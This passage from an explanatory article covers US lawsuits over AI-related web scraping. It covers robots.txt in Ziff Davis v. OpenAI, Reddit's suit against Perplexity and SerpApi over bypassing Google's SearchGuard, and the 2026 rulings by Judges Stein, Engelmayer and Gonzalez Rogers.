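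Ziff Davis then tried to amend its complaint to allege that reputable companies' crawlers obey robots.txt by default, and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the file after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein rejected the amendment as futile three days after his first ruling. He reasoned that robots.txt stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to have it obey, no matter how common that choice is.

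Ziff Davis's new argument had some force, because reconfiguring a crawler is a deliberate act. But the restraint OpenAI allegedly removed was in its own software, and Ziff Davis's websites had no barrier to disable. Stein's reading also fits the robots.txt standard, in which Koster and colleagues tell site owners who need to control access to use something else.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit predicts in *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?* that the ruling won't settle the issue. Sookman notes that Canadian publishers are making a similar argument against OpenAI in Ontario.

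Stein also ruled only on robots.txt. A firewall is closer to a locked gate. In 2026, the judge in Reddit's case accepted that CAPTCHAs and bot-detection systems can count as access controls, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). If Cloudflare is right about the disguised crawler, getting past the firewall could be a bigger legal problem for Perplexity than ignoring robots.txt.

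### Other claims that could use the file

The publishers' copyright claims don't depend on Section 1201, and copying can be illegal whatever the publisher put in robots.txt. OpenAI didn't ask Stein to dismiss Ziff Davis's main copyright claims at that stage.

The robots.txt file could still be evidence of what Perplexity knew. A publisher that disallowed PerplexityBot can show that it refused permission in advance, which makes it harder for Perplexity to claim consent. The refusal may also help show that any infringement was wilful.

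Reddit uses its own robots.txt file in this way, calling it "clear notice to all scrapers". It also cites Cloudflare's post as an example of how Perplexity treats other websites, and accuses Perplexity of bad faith as part of an unfair competition claim under New York law. To prove what happened in Cloudflare's test, Reddit would probably need Cloudflare's traffic records or a witness who could explain them.

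Federal copyright law can also block claims under state law. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim because that law already covers the unauthorised use of copyrighted works. Defendants can raise the same objection to unfair competition claims.

Frankfurt Kurnit identifies breach of contract as the other main theory. Some companies refer to robots.txt in their terms of service, such as Google, whose terms prohibit automated access that violates the instructions in these files. But a website owner would have to show that the company running the crawler had agreed to the terms, and a crawler can fetch a public page without clicking to accept them.

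Website owners might also sue for trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property, in this case their servers) or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that Stein's decision leaves both options open because it depends on the wording of Section 1201. Goldman, a law professor, still thinks the decision helps scrapers. The Supreme Court has suggested that access to a website may depend on whether its technological "gates" are up or down, and robots.txt, like a "keep off the grass" sign, does little to block access. When Goldman searched a legal database for cases mentioning robots.txt or robot exclusion, he found only 17.

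## How did Reddit say it caught Perplexity using its posts?

In its *Complaint* (2025), Reddit says it created a post that only Google could find, and that the text turned up in Perplexity's answers. Reddit compares this to marking banknotes and waiting for the robber to spend them. The complaint, filed the day before Belanger's October 2025 article, also contains the phrase "red-handed" used in the article's title. Advance, a large shareholder in Reddit, also owns Ars Technica's publisher.

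### From a Reddit post to a Perplexity answer

Anyone can read Reddit, but the company charges for copying it in bulk. It tries to keep out unapproved software by limiting how many requests an internet address can make, watching for unusual traffic and setting CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. Google and OpenAI have bought licences, but Perplexity has not.

Reddit alleges that Perplexity obtains Reddit posts through Google's search results, without having to get past Reddit's own defences. Suppose someone on Reddit recommends a jazz club in New York. Google copies the post under its licence and shows an extract when people search for jazz clubs. By Reddit's account, a scraping company runs the same search with software disguised as a person's browser and saves the results page. Perplexity gets the contents from the scraping company, and a language model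 uses the extract to write an answer that cites the original Reddit post.

The scraping company has to get past SearchGuard, Google's system for telling human searchers from automated ones. SearchGuard examines each search and sends the browser a challenge written in JavaScript, the language web pages use to run small programs. It may also show a CAPTCHA. Software that fails doesn't get the search results.

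Reddit sued three companies that it says bypass SearchGuard. SerpApi, in Texas, sells search results as data and tells customers they "don't need to care" about CAPTCHAs or blocking. Its founder, Julien Khaleghy, has described "creating fake browsers using a multitude of IP addresses" that Google mistakes for ordinary users. Oxylabs, in Lithuania, sells a similar service, along with access to proxies, which are computers that relay a request and hide where it came from. AWMProxy also sells proxies, and a Russian operator previously ran it in connection with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that shut down in 2021.

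The fourth defendant, Perplexity, is the alleged customer. SerpApi's website listed it as a client, but the complaint doesn't describe a specific deal between Perplexity and either of the other two companies.

### The test post

Reddit says only Google's search engine could crawl its test post, which wasn't accessible anywhere else on the internet. Within hours, Perplexity was producing the post's contents in reply to questions. Reddit concludes that Perplexity "and/or its Co-Defendants" must have scraped Google's results.

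If Reddit set up the test as it describes, this is good evidence that text from Google's results reaches Perplexity. It is weaker evidence about who took the text from Google, which Reddit leaves open by writing "and/or". SerpApi is the obvious candidate, but Perplexity could have used a scraping company that Reddit didn't sue, or scraped Google itself. Google also supplies search results in bulk to trusted partners. Reddit says none of the defendants has such an arrangement, but a partner could still have passed the text on.

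The complaint doesn't say when Reddit ran the test, how many posts it created or what it asked Perplexity. The most important omission is how Reddit kept every crawler except Google's away from the post. Another crawler could have ignored a robots.txt file, but if Reddit's servers checked that each visitor came from Google, it is much less likely that Perplexity got the post another way. Reddit also reports no comparison with another answer engine, whereas Cloudflare tried ChatGPT in its test with unlisted websites.

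The speed of the result suggests a live search. Nobody had much reason to look for such an obscure post before Reddit asked Perplexity about it, so Reddit's question may have triggered a Google search. The delay of a few hours may have been the time Google took to index the post.

In court, Perplexity (2026) said only that its answer contained text "similar to" the test post. It argued that even if the text came from a scraped results page, this wouldn't show that Perplexity had bypassed SearchGuard. It didn't offer another explanation for how it got the text, but a defendant doesn't have to do so in a motion to dismiss.

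### The forty-fold increase

In a May 2024 letter, Reddit told Perplexity to stop using its data without a licence, however Perplexity obtained it. Reddit says in its complaint that Perplexity then increased "the volume of citations to Reddit forty-fold". Its source for the figure, cited in a footnote, is a blog post by a cofounder of xfunnel, a company that studies how businesses appear in AI answers.

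In that post, *Did Perplexity Sign a Deal with Reddit?* (Bluman, 2025), xfunnel analysed 561,415 citations from 9 February to 6 April 2025. Reddit's share of Perplexity's citations rose from 0.11 per cent on 16 March to 4.55 per cent on 6 April.

The increase took three weeks and began about ten months after the letter. Bluman has no figures from before May 2024, so the post can't show whether Perplexity cited Reddit more or less often after receiving the letter. The post also gives Reddit's share of citations, not the number of citations, and doesn't explain how xfunnel chose the questions.

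Something seems to have changed in late March 2025. Perplexity may have found a new source of Reddit posts, as Reddit suspects, or it may have changed how its software ranks websites. Bluman guessed that the two companies had signed a licensing deal.

### Three billion results pages

Reddit also used a subpoena to obtain Google's figures on how many search results pages containing Reddit data each scraping company accessed automatically in the first 13 days of July 2025.

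| Company | 1–6 July | 7–13 July | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SerpApi | 784,006,306 | 1,057,744,585 | 1,841,750,891 |
| Oxylabs | 333,022,219 | 448,235,070 | 781,257,289 |
| AWMProxy | 217,954,929 | 264,232,011 | 482,186,940 |
| All three | 1,334,983,454 | 1,770,211,666 | 3,105,195,120 |

The total is about 3.1 billion, though the text of the complaint says "almost three billion". The complaint doesn't explain how Google recognised these searches or matched them to the three companies.

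Reddit doesn't say how many of the pages went to Perplexity. SerpApi's other listed customers include KPMG, Morgan Stanley, Shopify and the United Nations. Many of the searches may have had nothing to do with Reddit. When Reddit searched for "classic movies" with SerpApi's tool, for example, the results included extracts from Reddit posts even though the query didn't mention the site. The figures show that scraping Google is a very large business, but they give little evidence of Perplexity's part in it.

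### Perplexity's replies

After Reddit sued, Perplexity spokesperson Beejoli Shah said the company would fight for "users' rights to freely and fairly access public knowledge", according to Bloomberg News' *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping* (2025). In a statement on Reddit, Perplexity called the lawsuit a "show of force" in Reddit's negotiations with Google and OpenAI. It also said signing a licence would be "impossible" because it doesn't train foundation models, as Built In's *Reddit Isn't Just Suing Perplexity* reported.

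The claim about licensing isn't convincing. By Bluman's account, OpenAI's agreement with Reddit lets ChatGPT draw on current discussions when it answers questions, much as Perplexity does. A licence that doesn't involve training is therefore possible, whether or not Perplexity finds the price acceptable.

Perplexity has a stronger argument about who owns the posts. Reddit's users keep the copyright in what they write and give Reddit a non-exclusive licence. Nathan Barksdale, Perplexity's head of legal, told Bloomberg Law that as a Reddit user himself he hadn't necessarily given Reddit the rights it was now trying to profit from. Reddit's limited rights probably explain why it didn't sue for copyright infringement, since only a copyright's owner or exclusive licensee can do that. But Section 1201, which bans getting round technical controls, lets "any person injured" by a violation sue.

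Perplexity moved to dismiss the case in January 2026. It complained of a "daisy chain" of steps between itself and any wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026). Perplexity argued that Section 1201 forbids bypassing a technical barrier, not using material that someone else obtained by doing so. The federal appeals court for New York had drawn that distinction in *Corley*, a 2001 case about software for decrypting DVDs.

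Reddit amended its complaint in February. The first version said that Perplexity had "purchased" SerpApi's services, while the new one said that Perplexity "used" SerpApi's tools and ran the searches itself. It added that SerpApi lets customers choose settings such as location and language. Perplexity dismissed the changes as a "find and replace" exercise and pointed out that Reddit hadn't identified any search that Perplexity had run. Reddit replied in its *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) that it didn't need such details yet. It said Congress can't have meant to let a company direct circumvention "so long as someone else pushes the button".

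Perplexity's argument here is in tension with its defence against the newspapers. Against the newspapers, it says that the person who types a request is responsible for the copying, not the company whose machines do it. Against Reddit, it says that SerpApi's machines did the circumventing, not the customer who requested the results. A court could accept both arguments because they concern different laws.

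### Judge Engelmayer's ruling

On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of the case continue. He didn't decide whether Perplexity had scraped anything.

The defendants had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that anyone can read for free. Engelmayer disagreed because SearchGuard does keep some visitors out. According to Loeb & Loeb, he compared it to a facial-recognition system that opens the door of a house "for residents but not for other visitors". Reddit had similarly compared it to airport security, which all passengers have to go through even though most clear it easily.

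The comparison with a house shows how SearchGuard differs from robots.txt, which Judge Stein had refused to treat as an access control because a crawler can ignore it. It isn't a perfect comparison, because SearchGuard admits any human, not just a chosen few.

Section 1201 also requires the barrier to operate with the copyright owner's authority. Perplexity argued that neither Reddit nor its users had any say in how SearchGuard works. Engelmayer held that they didn't need to approve the particular technology, as long as they had broadly authorised Google to control access. Users had given Reddit rights over their posts, and Reddit alleged that its agreement with Google required Google to protect them. Under a stricter rule, as Reddit had argued, an author who sells e-books through a large retailer might lose protection for not having approved the retailer's software.

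SerpApi had also argued that the extracts in Google's results are too short to be protected by copyright. Engelmayer replied that the rule against protecting short phrases covers names, titles and slogans, usually of one to four words. One extract Reddit gave as an example was several sentences long and called the Village Vanguard, a New York jazz club, "hallowed ground".

For Perplexity, the most important part of the ruling was that the company itself could be a circumventor. One part of Section 1201 covers companies that supply tools for getting around a barrier, and another covers whoever uses them. Engelmayer put SerpApi in the first group and held that Perplexity could plausibly belong in the second, because Reddit alleged that Perplexity chose the settings and ran the searches. Reddit still has to prove this. If Perplexity just bought a finished collection of data, the argument that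 it was "downstream" of any circumvention becomes much stronger.

Engelmayer dismissed three claims:

- **Trafficking in tools that defeat copy protection (SerpApi only).** SearchGuard decides who gets a results page but doesn't control what they do with it afterwards, so he held that it isn't copy protection.
- **Unfair competition.** He held that federal copyright law overrides this state-law claim, because it was essentially about unauthorised copying.
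- **Unjust enrichment.** This claim failed for the same reason.

Perplexity still faces the circumvention and civil conspiracy claims. The conspiracy claim survived because an agreement to bypass SearchGuard involves more than copying.

### Google's own lawsuit

Eleven days earlier, Judge Gonzalez Rogers in California had dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi over the same system. She permanently dismissed the claims about results pages with no copyrighted content. She wrote that on those pages "SearchGuard cannot be said to effectively control access", according to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO's and Webmasters, Googles' SERPAPI "Scraping" Lawsuit Tossed*. Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, and a page of only facts and links may not contain any.

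Other results pages do contain copyrighted material, such as licensed photographs. Google could try again over these pages if it alleged that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. In its first complaint, Google said that it held licences but did not say what they required. Engelmayer distinguished Reddit's case because Reddit had described specific restrictions in its agreement with Google. The two decisions are therefore easier to reconcile than their outcomes suggest. Although Google built SearchGuard, it had the harder task because most of the material SearchGuard protects belongs to other people.

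Google amended its complaint, relying heavily on Reddit. It quoted Reddit's statement that Reddit had always authorised partners to protect its content. Google also alleged that Reddit, suspecting that scrapers were reselling its posts, "specifically asked Google to employ technical measures", according to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms*. That request would also help Reddit, because it is more direct evidence of authorisation than a general licence clause.

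Google also cited its own privacy policy and agreements with two unnamed partners. In August, SerpApi (2026) asked the judge to dismiss the new complaint too, objecting that Google had neither disclosed nor quoted the agreements. If Google pursues the case, it may have to hand over contracts it would prefer to keep confidential.

### The Reddit case since the ruling

Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, cited the California decision in its own motion to dismiss. Engelmayer let the circumvention claim against it continue because Reddit had alleged enough activity in the United States, but he dismissed the copy-protection and unjust enrichment claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. Reddit couldn't locate AWMProxy, and the judge agreed to let the case go ahead without it.

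SerpApi has filed an antitrust counterclaim against Reddit, and Reddit has asked Judge Engelmayer to dismiss it. He has paused the exchange of evidence on the counterclaim while he decides. Perplexity has added a free speech defence under the First Amendment.

Perplexity has also changed lawyers. It asked to replace Keker, Van Nest with Proskauer Rose, the firm defending SerpApi against Google. Reddit objected because Proskauer had once represented it in a whistleblower case. Perplexity withdrew the request before the judge ruled on the possible conflict of interest, and hired Mayer Brown instead.

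The new lawyers take over a case that may depend on SerpApi's customer records. If Perplexity ran searches through SerpApi, those records could show what it searched for, when, and with which settings. Reddit has so far been unable to give any of these details.
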